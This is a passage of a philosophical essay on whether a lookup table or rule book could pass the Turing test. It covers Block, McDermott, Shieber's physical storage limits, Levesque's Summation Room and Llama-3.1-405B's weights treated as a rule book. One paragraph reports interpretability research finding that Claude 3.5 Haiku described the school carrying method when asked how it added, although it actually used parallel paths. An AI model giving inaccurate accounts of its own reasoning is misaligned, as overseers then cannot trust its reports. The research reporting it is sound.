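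Some tricks do save a great deal of space. McDermott imagines a judge who gives his name as Pradeep and says that he will ask about it later. A pure table needs a separate subtree for every possible name, although these subtrees differ only in the name. A program can store the name in a memory location and use a single subtree for all of them. But a programmer who adds enough devices like this ends up with a program instead of a smaller table, and that program has to deal with grammar, meaning and changes of topic, the hard problems that the table was supposed to avoid.

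McDermott therefore requires the table to be exhaustive. The same rule makes sense for the room, because a book that tells the person to note down a name and insert it into later replies is already becoming a computing rule book. Block admits that tricks only postpone the explosion. He hopes they might postpone it long enough to cover ordinary conversation, but he doesn't show how.

### Tests with no fixed length

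Block's programmers have to know the maximum length of the test, but not when the judge will stop. A table written for ten hours also covers every shorter test, so letting the judge stop at a random moment makes no difference by itself. A critic who thinks it unfair that the programmers know the maximum would have to propose a test without one.

Block replies that people, too, can pass tests only up to some maximum length. Few could pass a ninety-year test, and nobody could pass a five-hundred-year one. At his rate of 100 sentences an hour, the number of strings in a ninety-year table would have more than a billion digits, but it would still be finite. Even if medicine ended natural deaths, accidents would eventually kill everyone, and the programmers could write a table long enough to cover the median lifespan.

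One could answer that a person who escaped accidents could go on conversing forever, while a table must run out. Block doubts that a person could, because human memory is finite. If people can remember only 200 years of conversation, the programmers could write conversations that loop back to their beginning after 1,000 years, and no human judge would notice the repetition.

The critic's best reply is that people's mechanisms for language have unlimited capacity, and that only boredom, limited memory and death stop people from using all of it. Block accepts that this may be a real difference between people and his machine. But the difference is in internal mechanisms, which people who define intelligence by behaviour wanted to leave out. For the room, Block's simpler reply about mortality is enough, since the native speakers it has to match also die.

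### Who or what could write the table

Even with unlimited storage, someone or something would have to fill in the entries. People could not finish the second turn. If all 8 billion people on Earth each wrote one reply per second, they would need about a day and a half to answer the 10¹⁵ possible opening sentences. The second turn needs 10³⁰ replies, and if they had started at the Big Bang, they would have written less than 1 per cent of them by now. Recordings of real conversations would also supply too few. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and if each had spoken a billion sentences, or one about every two seconds for seventy years, the total would be only 10²⁰.

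Another of McDermott's ground rules excludes a table written by a team. The table must not come from sentient beings acting out all the possible replies, because the judge would then really be talking to them. He starts with an actor who answers the judge live while pretending to be Aunt Bertha, which is obviously cheating. If 10³⁶⁷ tiny actors instead each prepare a reply to one possible remark, and the machine plays back the one that fits, the judge is still hearing from actors, with a short delay. With enough actors, they can stay two turns ahead, then three, until they have recorded the entire tree in advance. McDermott sees no point along the way at which the judge stops communicating with them.

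There does seem to be such a point, however. What the judge says determines what the actors prepare next while they are only a few turns ahead, but nothing the judge says reaches them once they have recorded everything. Block uses this difference to distinguish his machine from a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies, but only because someone at the other end hears the questions. In any case, whether a table written by actors deserves credit for passing doesn't affect whether the room could exist, since a room whose book recorded the work of countless scriptwriters would still match Searle's description.

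The table could also arise by chance. Block mentions a cosmic accident and says the resulting machine would be just as unintelligent as the original. Such an accident is logically possible but extremely improbable. Even if half of all random replies were sensible, a table with just 100 entries would contain only sensible replies about once in 10³⁰ tries. As McDermott notes, people could never inspect more than a tiny fraction of the full table to confirm that its replies were sensible.

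McDermott's own proposal is that a machine could produce the table automatically. It depends on his remaining ground rule, that a computational account of the human mind must stay an open possibility. (If no program could have a mind, he argues, then any program that passed the test would be unintelligent, and nobody would need Block's table to show it.) Suppose, then, that there is a working program that models Aunt Bertha. It reads the judge's remark, updates its stored beliefs, types a reply and returns to the start. A compiler, which is a program that rewrites other programs, can turn this one into a table:

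1. It replaces the step that reads a remark with a separate branch for each possible remark.
2. Within each branch it now knows the remark in advance, so it can work out the reply and the updated beliefs and store them.
3. It does the same for the next turn inside every branch, and continues until the hour runs out.
4. It discards the beliefs, because every effect they could have on a reply is already in the table.

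The result is a huge list of instructions, each of which says what to type after a particular series of remarks from the judge. Every step preserves the program's behaviour, and McDermott can find no plausible point at which its intelligence would disappear. He concludes that if the original program has mental states, so does the table, and that Block therefore hasn't shown that a program without a mind could pass the Turing test.

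This conclusion is open to doubt. Block holds that intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies, and the compiler replaces a program that reasons its way to a reply with a table that only retrieves one. Even if each change along the way is small, together they can add up to a large one. McDermott's account also seems to conflict with his ban on actors. To work out the replies, the compiler has to carry out the model's own operations for every possible conversation. If the model has a mind when it runs, then a sentient Aunt Bertha acts out all the replies while the table is being compiled.

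The proposal does, though, explain where the entries could come from much better than the alternatives do, and it no longer requires a model of the human mind. Any program that converses well enough will do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) remarks that GPT-4 can seem like a thought experiment come to life, and compares it with Block's machine. A language model is not itself such a table. The 405 billion numbers in Llama-3.1-405B, for example, are far too few to store a separate reply to each of 10¹⁵ opening sentences. But once someone fixes the random choices it makes in picking words, it gives a definite reply to every possible course of a short conversation. Less than a terabyte of data therefore determines every entry in a table for a 15-minute test. Nobody could write that table out, but anyone who has the program can put it in the room instead.

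## How long a conversation a physical table could sustain

Block's table for an hour-long test would not fit in the universe, although a table for a short enough conversation would fit on a sheet of paper. The critical test length is the length of conversation beyond which no lookup table that fits in the universe could keep passing. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, puts this length at less than a minute of speech.

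He defends the Turing test against Block. He accepts that the table is logically possible, so passing the test doesn't strictly prove that a machine isn't one. But he argues that, given some very weak assumptions about physics, a judge can become almost certain that a machine isn't a table by holding enough conversations with it.

The number of conversations matters because a table covering only the ones that took place would be small. A thousand one-minute conversations contain about 200,000 words, no more than a long novel. The table becomes enormous only because its writers don't know which thousand conversations the judges will choose. Shieber therefore has to show that success in the conversations judges tried is good evidence of success in those they didn't.

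### What a run of good conversations proves

He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. In such a proof, one party (the prover) convinces another (the verifier) of a claim by answering random challenges. Suppose the prover claims that two large diagrams of dots and lines have different patterns of connections, and the verifier cannot check this herself. She secretly picks one diagram, scrambles its layout and asks him which it was. If the patterns differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the scrambled copy matches both diagrams and he can only guess. His chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

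In a Turing test, a judge infers a machine's ability to converse from a sample of its conversations. Shieber explains this reasoning with a dartboard that is black except for a red region of unknown size. The board stands for all the conversations a judge might start, and the red region for those in which the machine would reply sensibly. Someone throws darts at the board at random. If three of four land in the red, the region could still be quite small, but if 75 of 100 do, it very probably covers at least half the board.

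Shieber says a machine has a general capacity if it would reply sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations. The judges hold k conversations, chosen at random, and the machine passes if it replies sensibly in more than three-quarters of them. A machine without the general capacity then has a chance of less than e^(−k/16) of passing. In general, if the capacity requires sensible replies in more than a fraction l of all conversations, and the test requires them in more than a fraction s of the sample, the bound is e^(−ck), where c = (s − l)²/(2(1 − l)). With l = 1/2 and s = 3/4, c is 1/16.

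For 100 conversations the bound is about 1 in 500, for 300 it is about 1 in 10⁸, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. Shieber gives 1 in 10¹⁰ for 300 conversations, which doesn't follow from his formula, but the error is harmless because the bound is far above the true probability. If a machine replies sensibly in exactly half of all conversations, the chance that it does so in at least 75 out of 100 is about 1 in 3.5 million, and the chance that it does so in at least 225 out of 300 is below 1 in 10¹⁷.

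Someone who thinks a general capacity should mean 80 per cent of conversations can raise both thresholds, but the judges will then need a larger sample. The test is also fair to people, because if they reply sensibly 99 per cent of the time, their chance of falling below three-quarters shrinks exponentially too as the sample grows.

The reasoning can fail if the judges are careless. If a judge asks only what she knows the machine can handle, the transcript may be impressive, but it isn't evidence of a general capacity, so readers have to trust whoever asked the questions. The machine must also take only one test at a time. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes two tests at once by passing each judge's messages to the other, so the judges have a sensible conversation with each other rather than with the machine.

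### How much the universe can store

Each bit of information in the judge's remarks represents a choice between two equally likely options, so it doubles the number of possible conversations. Remarks containing n bits in total allow about 2ⁿ conversations. A store of S bits can hold at most S replies, so the table cannot cover every conversation once n exceeds the base-2 logarithm of S. Because this limit is logarithmic, a store a thousand times larger can handle only about ten more bits, or about two more English words. Covering only half of the possible conversations, as the sampling argument allows, raises the limit by only one bit.

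To find the largest possible S, Shieber starts from the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Storing information on any smaller scale would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. One bit in every cube of that width gives 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could have affected the room since the Big Bang has a volume of less than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres. Multiplying the two gives 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. The base-2 logarithm of that is about 670 bits. English text carries about one bit per character, or five bits per word, so the table could sustain a conversation of about 140 words. That is about 40 seconds of speech at 200 words a minute.

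Five bits per word is a low figure, which lets a table of a given size cover longer conversations. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* counts 10⁴⁰⁰ conversations of 100 words by treating all 10,000 words in the vocabulary as equally likely at every point, which is about 13 bits per word. Real speech is much more predictable. At five bits per word, there are only about 10¹⁵⁰ possible conversations of 100 words.

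Shannon estimated the information in English in 1951 by having people guess the next letter of a text, and researchers can now do the same with language models. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a result consistent with his one bit per character. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that text keeps getting slightly more predictable as the model is given more of it, up to at least 10,000 characters. This helps the table only a little, because the critical length is about 700 characters and gains beyond that don't matter. Even at half a bit per character, the table would run out after about 270 words. *From "um" to "yeah"* (Bergey and DeDeo, 2024) measured 4.04 bits per word in recorded English conversation, which would raise Shieber's 140 words to about 165.

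The universe's capacity is probably far below 10²⁰⁰ bits. According to the holographic principle, the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, not its volume. Storing information takes energy, and too much energy in one region creates a black hole, whose information content is proportional to its surface area. By this limit, the universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits, enough for about 80 words from the judge. The physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate, which leaves out any storage in gravity, is 10⁹⁰ bits, enough for 60 words.

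The holographic bound also rules out Block's head-sized table made of infinitely divisible matter, because the limit depends only on the size of the region, not on how finely its matter can be divided. Shieber calls the bound a pure principle of physics. That is a little strong, since physicists derived it from theory and have not tested it directly, but Block would need a region where it fails, and nobody has found one. In any case, Block has given up the physical claim. Commenting online as NedBlock (2010), he wrote that "of course the machine is impossible" and that his point was conceptual.

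Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, 1,000 orders of magnitude more than Shieber estimated, the table could sustain only about 4,000 bits of conversation, or 800 words, which takes four minutes to say.

### Replies that have to arrive in time

A table spread across the universe would also be too slow, because a reply stored a light year away takes at least a year to reach the judge. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, accounts for this delay. He first repeats the earlier calculation without rounding up and finds that a table filling the accessible universe could sustain 36.6 seconds of conversation. A signal can travel only 36.6 light seconds in that time, so nothing stored farther away can contribute. A table that fits within that distance lasts 27.2 seconds. This shortens the usable distance again, which reduces the time to 27.1 seconds,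 and repeating the step hardly changes the result.

If the signal has to go out and come back, the limit is 26.9 seconds. If every reply has to arrive within about a second, the limit is 26.2 seconds. A store the size of the Earth could sustain 25.2 seconds of conversation. The figures are close because the length of the conversation grows only with the logarithm of the table's size.

Once the delay is included, the limit no longer depends on the age of the universe. The age had little effect before, since a universe ten times older would have raised the limit only from 36.6 seconds to 37.2, but Shieber regarded it as the last assumption in his argument that was not a law of physics.

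His figures in seconds assume speech at 200 words a minute, but Turing tests use typing. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) puts skilled typing at 40 to 80 words a minute, with most office workers near the lower end. The table below converts his results into words and into typing time at 40 words a minute.

| Store | Speech | Words | Typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible universe, one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 s | 122 | 3 min |
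| Everything light can reach during the test, same density | 27.1 s | 90 | 2 min 15 s |
| Everything light can reach, surface-area bound | 18.1 s | 60 | 1 min 30 s |
| Sphere one mile in radius, one bit per Planck volume | 23.1 s | 77 | 1 min 55 s |
| Sphere one mile in radius, a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 s | 19 | 28 s |

Only the last row uses a storage density that engineers might hope to reach, a trillion bits per cubic centimetre. In a blog post, *…“blockhead” argument…*, Shieber says that a memorizing machine could pass a test of "no more than a few seconds" and that he assumes only the laws of physics. His calculations give a few seconds for the store in the last row, but they give between 18 and 27 seconds when he assumes only the laws of physics.

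Searle's rule book is on paper, which holds much less. Five million sheets would fill a room of about 30 cubic metres from floor to ceiling. With a hundred short replies on each sheet, the table would hold 500 million replies, enough to cover about 29 bits of input. It would run out after about six words from the judge.

### Why the language makes no difference

The calculation depends on how much information the judge's remarks contain, so it applies to any language in which people can say as much as they can in English. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* describes a study by Christophe Coupé and colleagues of 17 languages, including Mandarin. The languages ranged from about 5 to 8 bits per syllable, but speakers of languages with less information per syllable spoke faster, so all the languages conveyed about 39 bits per second.

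That is more than twice the rate of about 17 bits per second that Shieber assumes. Bergey and DeDeo measured only 13 in English conversation. They explain that their measure takes more context into account, which makes the next word easier to predict. For example, "protein" is a rare word, but it's not surprising in a sentence about eating more fish. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) mentions an even lower estimate of 10 bits per second for everything a person does, though other researchers dispute it.

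Replacing Shieber's rate with these figures changes his 27 seconds to 12 seconds at 39 bits per second, 34 seconds at 13, and 45 seconds at 10. Even at the slowest rate, the table could handle less than a minute of the judge's speech. The choice of measure matters more than the choice of language, since a language in which people conveyed information half as fast as in English would only double the time. The table could last much longer only if the judge were severely restricted in what she could say. If she could say only yes or no, for example, a table within the holographic bound could last for about 400 turns.

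### Ways to make a table last longer

Shieber converts bits into seconds as if the judge did all the talking. Only the judge's remarks make the tree branch, so if the machine speaks for half the time, the 27 seconds become 54. The machine could extend the conversation much further by making long speeches. McDermott notes that some programs in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, use up time by printing long prepared passages. So it is better to measure the critical length by the number of words the judge gets to say, which the machine can't use up.

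Some real tests are short by this measure. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute trials, judges sent each witness about four messages. At ten words each, that makes 40 words, fewer than the 60 to 90 that the laws of physics allow a table to handle, so those trials may not strictly rule out a table. But 40 words contain about 200 bits, so the table would need roughly 10⁶⁰ replies. Even at one bit per reply and a terabit per cubic centimetre, it would fill a sphere more than two light days in radius, and many of the replies would arrive days after the test had ended.

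Another objection is that judges don't choose conversations independently and with every possible conversation equally likely, as Shieber's formula assumes. Equal chances would make a poor test because, by McDermott's counts, only about one in 10⁶²¹ possible 500-character messages consists mostly of ordinary words. A machine that replied "That makes no sense" to everything would score almost perfectly.

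The formula works for any fixed way of choosing conversations, provided that the choices are independent. Judges who copy each other's questions would therefore weaken the evidence. If judges mostly ask what people normally ask, a good score shows that the machine can handle more than half of normal conversations, which is the ability we care about. The storage estimate already allows for predictable remarks, because they contain fewer bits. Shieber points out that judges can reach a reliable verdict sooner by using earlier conversations to design more revealing ones.

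A partial table, which stores replies only to the most likely remarks, has some chance of working with predictable judges. But the longer the conversation, the more likely it is to include a remark the table doesn't cover. If the table covers 90 per cent of what a judge says at each turn, it has about a 12 per cent chance of lasting 20 turns and a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting 50. To have a 75 per cent chance of lasting 50 turns, it would have to cover more than 99.4 per cent of the judge's remarks at every turn.

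A judge who suspects she is talking to a table can also make her remarks much less predictable than ordinary speech. She could type 30 random digits, chat about something else, and then ask for the seventeenth digit. A person would scroll up to find it. The table needs a separate branch for each of the 10³⁰ possible numbers, because its writers can't know which digit she will ask about. A store one mile in radius, at a terabit per cubic centimetre, holds fewer than 2 × 10²⁸ bits, which is too few. About 120 digits, which fit easily into one message, would require more branches than any table within the holographic bound could hold.

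Compressing the table would save far more space, and nothing in Shieber's calculation limits how much it can be compressed. But the person would then have to work out each reply, so the compressed table would be a rule book for computing replies, and the limit on tables wouldn't apply to it. Shieber makes the same distinction when he requires that a machine's storage not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. This excludes a machine that has memorised its replies, but not one that computes them with a compact program.

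## A rule book that computes its answers

A rule book that tells the person how to work out each reply can be far smaller than one that stores every reply. Conversation is too complicated for an exact comparison, so the computer scientist Hector Levesque used addition instead in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009).

### The Summation Room

Levesque imagines a room whose occupant cannot add. Each incoming slip lists twenty ten-digit numbers, and the occupant has to send back the total. He could use a book arranged as a nested table, with ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on down to the twentieth level, where he finds the total and copies it out.

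This book needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Even if the universe had 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, which is Levesque's generous estimate, each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ totals. A partial table would be useless. If it held 10²⁰ totals, which Levesque put at the limit of what engineers could store in 2009, it would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of covering a random list.

The other book is a pamphlet with four parts:

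1. A ten-by-ten grid gives a two-digit number for any pair of digits. Row 7 and column 5, for example, give 12.
2. A rule uses the grid three times to add one digit to a running total of up to three digits.
3. Another rule repeats this for all twenty digits in a column.
4. The last rule takes the ten columns from right to left. The person writes down the final digit of each column's total and carries the rest into the next column.

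In a small example with only three numbers, 47, 85 and 69, the right-hand column gives 7 + 5 = 12 and then 12 + 9 = 21. The person writes 1 and carries 2. The next column gives 2 + 4 = 6, 6 + 8 = 14 and 14 + 6 = 20, so the answer is 201. He doesn't need to know that the grid contains sums. Levesque points out that the book would work just as well with unfamiliar symbols in place of the digits.

A full list takes 3 × 20 × 10 = 600 lookups in the grid. Levesque also describes books between these two extremes, which store more sums and require less work.

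| What the book stores | Entries | Lookups for one list |
|---|---|---|
| The total of every possible list | 10²⁰⁰ | 1 |
| The sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰ | 20, plus the carries |
| The sum of every pair of two-digit numbers | 10,000 | 300 at most |
| The sum of every pair of single digits | 100 | 600 |

The pamphlet's advantage increases with the length of the list. Each extra number multiplies the size of the complete table by ten billion but adds only thirty lookups for a reader of the pamphlet. Computer scientists call the table's growth exponential and the growth in lookups polynomial. A quantity grows polynomially with n if it stays below a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n². It grows exponentially if each increase of one in n multiplies it by the same factor, as in 2ⁿ. When n is 10, n² is 100 and 2ⁿ is 1,024. When n is 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about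 10³⁰.

### What a reader of the pamphlet can do

In his answer to the systems reply, Searle has the person memorise the rule book and assumes that the person would still not understand Chinese. Levesque objects that this depends on the book. A book could tell the person to translate each message into English using its later chapters, think of an answer and translate it into Chinese. Anyone who memorised that book would learn Chinese, but only as a second language, so the book would be no use to a computer that has no first language.

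Levesque thinks the two addition books differ in a similar way. Someone who memorised the giant table would only be looking up totals, but someone who memorised the pamphlet would really be adding, because its rules are much like the ones children learn at school. He might not realise this, and might never have heard of addition. Levesque compares him to Bob, who speaks French but doesn't know that it is Alice's first language, and so can speak her first language without knowing that he can.

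The amount of stored material doesn't determine whether someone is adding. A person who uses stored sums of ten-digit numbers to work through a list is adding in base ten billion. Levesque cares about general competence. As written, the pamphlet covers only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, but one more page would extend it to lists of any length, so he accepts that its reader can add. He wouldn't say this of a person who had memorised the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers and only ever recited them, because that procedure doesn't show how to handle anything longer.

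Levesque also doubts that a more devious book could produce the right totals without addition. Once the complete table is too large to store, the person has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. Levesque would call any such procedure addition, however bizarre. He mentions a fast multiplication method from 1962 that is very different from the school method but is clearly still multiplication.

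Researchers have since found strange methods of addition inside language models. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer, the other works out its last digit exactly, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, its reply described the school method of carrying the 1. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating these points, in a way that resembles adding hours on a clock face. Levesque could reasonably call both procedures addition.

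Another case is harder to classify. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, tested small models from 2023 and 2024 on adding three-digit numbers without showing their working. Two of them, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, write the answer one digit at a time from the left, so each digit depends on carries from columns not yet written. They seem to take only the next column into account. That works for 147 + 293, because 4 + 9 always produces a carry. In 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on the last column and their first digit is a guess. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that this shortcut gets the first digit right 97.4 per cent of the time with two numbers, and the two models scored 97.1 and 94.6 per cent. With four numbers the shortcut should succeed only about 88 per cent of the time, and the models did get worse as the lists grew.

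This procedure is neither a table nor quite addition. Levesque could reply that it would fail in the Summation Room, where every total must be right, but conversation doesn't require that level of accuracy.

### From addition to conversation

Levesque moves from addition to Chinese by challenging Searle. If nobody can fake a twelve-digit answer to a 200-digit message, he asks, why should an unrestricted conversation in Chinese be easier to fake? Levesque admits that "we can only wave our hands" about what a real book for Chinese would contain.

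The argument against tables also applies to conversation, because a long conversation can take far too many courses for any table to cover. The claim that every other method amounts to the real ability is harder to apply, because a remark, unlike a sum, has many acceptable replies, and people forgive mistakes. A collection of rough shortcuts that each fail now and then might therefore do well in conversation, although it would fail in the Summation Room. Longer tests and better judges would expose more of the failures, but the book doesn't have to be perfect, since native speakers make mistakes too.

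The step from following a procedure to understanding is weaker still. Anyone who reliably gets totals by a suitable procedure can add, whether or not he knows what he is doing, but Searle denies that understanding Chinese is like this. Levesque also admits that the person may not know he is dealing with numbers, much as Searle's man in the Chinese Room doesn't know that he is answering questions about hamburgers. The man may acquire a real skill, as Levesque says, but whether that rescues the systems reply is a separate question.

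The Summation Room shows that a task can be physically impossible with a lookup table but easy with a procedure. There may still be no procedure for conversation, and Levesque leaves open whether a book for Chinese could exist.

### Must every successful program be enormous?

Some critics of AI have argued that no program could do everything that people do. The physicist Roger Penrose based such an argument on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He said that a computer that follows fixed formal rules can never "see" that its own rules are consistent, whereas human mathematicians can.

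Scott Aaronson answers Penrose with the lookup table in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. Penrose relied on computability theory, the branch of mathematics that covers what a computer could do with unlimited time and memory. The table for a test of fixed length is finite, so a program with unlimited memory could contain it and pass. Computability theory therefore doesn't rule out a computer passing the Turing test.

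Penrose anticipated this reply. He objected that a computer could just as well contain lists of false theorems, and that it would produce the right outputs only by an absurdly unlikely accident. Aaronson thinks this gives up the original claim, because Penrose set out to name something that people can do and computers can't, but is now asking how the computer produces its outputs.

Aaronson suggests that a sceptic could instead make a claim about resources: every program that passes the test needs time, memory or program text that grows exponentially with the test's length, so the astronomical table is essentially the best anyone can do. If so, no computer in our universe could pass a long test. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested a variant to him, in which an efficient program exists but finding it would take exponential resources.

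Neither claim is obviously false, but Aaronson knows of no good evidence for the first. It would gain strong support if people could quickly solve problems that seem to take computers an enormous time. The natural candidates are the NP-complete problems, such as very large Sudoku puzzles, whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find. A fast method for one would give a fast method for all. It would also let people split enormous numbers into their prime factors, which nobody can do unaided. A mathematical proof of the sceptic's claim is also a long way off, since mathematicians have not even proved that NP-complete problems cannot be solved in polynomial time.

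The claim would be much easier to refute, because one efficient program that kept passing as the tests grew longer would be strong evidence against it.

One might object that growth rates are a poor guide to conversations of human length, because they describe what happens as n increases without limit. Aaronson gives two extreme examples. A program that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient, but it needs more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ steps even when n is 2. If n is the number of words in the conversation, a program that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps needs only about 22,000 steps after a billion words, even though it counts as inefficient. A conversation that long would take more than sixty years at one word every two seconds.

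Aaronson replies that such cases are rare in practice, and that polynomial programs are usually usable while exponential ones are not. He also doubts that it makes sense to extend the Turing test to unlimited lengths. But the objection is right about whether the room could exist, because that depends on the book's actual size at the actual length of the test. The growth rate is only a guide to that size. The table fails because, on Block's figures, each sentence from the judge multiplies the table's size by 10¹⁵.

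Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, go further than Aaronson. Following the computer scientist Ian Parberry, they call the Chinese Room impossible, because the person could not handle an exponentially large table fast enough to satisfy the judge. This is a good objection to a room that uses a table, but Searle never said that the rule book was a table. Šekrst and Skansi also say that a giant table computes its answers without really solving the problem. A judge who sees only the replies couldn't tell whether the problem had been solved in their sense, so this second point doesn't affect whether the room could exist.

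They also give reasons not to rely too much on efficiency. A slow system might be conscious, and a fast one need not be, since an ordinary computer multiplies ten-digit numbers with ease. So efficiency matters a great deal to whether someone could build the room, but it doesn't settle whether anything in the room understands.

### A proof that the book must compute

In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Kang-Sin Choi claims to prove that the rule book can't be a table of answers. A Chinese speaker can answer questions such as "What is four times thirty-seven?", and the judge can ask this about any two numbers. There are infinitely many pairs of numbers, so the table would need infinitely many entries. A physical book has finitely many pages, so its section on arithmetic must contain a procedure. Choi applies the same reasoning to geography, history and every other subject on which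 people can keep thinking of new questions.

The proof fails for any real test, because a judge with limited time can ask only finitely many questions and a finite table could answer them all. The room's arithmetic also only has to match that of a native speaker, who would make mistakes with large numbers and refuse to multiply two numbers of a thousand digits. The witness in Turing's sample dialogue gets an addition wrong.

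Counting the possible questions gives a better argument than appealing to infinity. Levesque's list of numbers, with spaces between them, takes up about 220 characters, so it would fit into one of the 300-character messages in Jones and Bergen's trials. A patient person with a pencil could add it up, but a table covering every list the judge might send would not fit in the universe. If the test allows time for such questions and judges expect an answer, the book needs a procedure for addition. The room could still refuse to answer, as many people would in a casual chat.

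The case for the rest of the conversation also depends on counting. Choi uses counting for conversations of limited length, and it leads to the same conclusion as Shieber's calculation. So Choi is right that a book for long conversations has to compute, but the reason is that the universe has a finite size.

Choi wants to do more than rule out tables, so he proposes that a system knows a subject if its description stays the same size while the number of different questions it can answer grows without limit. He estimates that the school method of multiplication, including the times table, takes about 800 bits to describe, and it works for numbers of any length. Choi says that an electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length computes without knowing, because engineers have to add components to handle longer numbers.

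This view is stricter than Levesque's. He says that someone who follows a pamphlet for fixed-length lists of numbers can add. The disagreement doesn't affect whether the room could exist, because a circuit wide enough for any number a judge could type would give the same answers as a general method. Choi counts language models among the systems that know, but leaves the question of understanding for later work.

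### A rule book that already exists

None of these arguments produces a book for conversation, but the weights of Llama-3.1-405B would serve as one. These are the numbers that determine how the model responds, and Meta has made them available for anyone to download. Judges in Jones and Bergen's trials picked this model as the human in 56 per cent of its games. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) lists it as text-only, so it is purely symbolic in the sense that matters for Searle.

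The model has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Printed in hexadecimal notation, which uses the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F, each weight would take four characters, for a total of 1.62 trillion. A 500-page volume with 3,000 characters per page holds 1.5 million characters, so the weights would fill about 1.08 million volumes. At three centimetres per volume, they would take up about 32 kilometres of shelves.

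The room would therefore be a large library. It would also need about one more volume for the model's vocabulary, and a much shorter text with the instructions and the persona. The trials were in English, so Searle's version would need the weights of a model equally good at Chinese. The rule book would have the same form but contain different numbers.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own technical paper, gives the dimensions of the calculation. The person would have to do the following:

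1. Divide the conversation so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of 128,000. For each token, copy out the list of 16,384 numbers that the book assigns to it.
2. Take these lists through 126 rounds of arithmetic, called layers. In each layer, first add to each token's list a mixture of information from the tokens before it. Multiplications of the lists with one another and with the weights determine how much each earlier token contributes. The list for "it", for instance, can take in information from the noun that "it" stands for.
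3. In the same layer, multiply each list by further weights, add up the products, put the results through a simple formula, multiply and add again, and add the outcome to the list.
4. After the last layer, use the final token's list to calculate a score for each of the 128,000 tokens that could come next.
5. Turn the scores into probabilities, pick a token by rolling dice, write it down and start again with the longer text.

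A small example shows how the last two steps work. Suppose the final list has two numbers, 2 and 1, and there are only two possible next words. The book gives the weights 1 and 3 for "tea", and 2 and 0 for "mud". The score for "tea" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, and the score for "mud" is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4. The person raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the two results. This gives "tea" a probability of 73 per cent and "mud" 27 per cent.

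The person never needs to know what a token means. Searle's man could follow every step, though perhaps no one could do this much arithmetic by hand.

The model also provides evidence against the exponential claim, which should worry Aaronson's sceptic. Its weights stay the same however long the conversation gets. The model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the conversation's length, which is polynomial. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives the model's maximum length as about 128,000 tokens. At four characters per token, that is around 90,000 English words, or more than seven hours of speech.

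To cover the first 100 words a judge types, a complete table would need about 10¹⁵⁰ replies, whereas Llama's weights contain about 6.5 × 10¹² bits. A program can therefore be far smaller than the table, at least for conversations as long as those Llama has sustained. Kalai's variant fails at these lengths too, because Meta did find the weights. A sceptic can still claim that the necessary resources grow explosively at some greater length, since no trial has tested such a model for an hour or more. But the sceptic would need a reason to expect a sudden change.

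### Memorised text and computed replies

Llama's weights have too few bits to store a separate answer to every possible input, even if inputs were only three tokens long. But language models do memorise some passages from their training text, and Llama could still rely heavily on these. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This probability is normally tiny, because even a model that gave each correct token a 90 per cent chance would produce all 50 only about once in 200 attempts. A high probability for the whole passage is therefore good evidence that the model has memorised it.

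Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama-3.1-70B, a smaller version of the 405-billion-weight model, had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. It reproduced nearly all of the Harry Potter novel when given just the opening words.

The weights have room for only a small part of the training text, though. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences. These contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, Llama-3.1-405B could memorise about 1.5 trillion bits. Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which contain roughly 60 trillion bits at one bit per character. The model could therefore have memorised only about 2.5 per cent of its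 training text.

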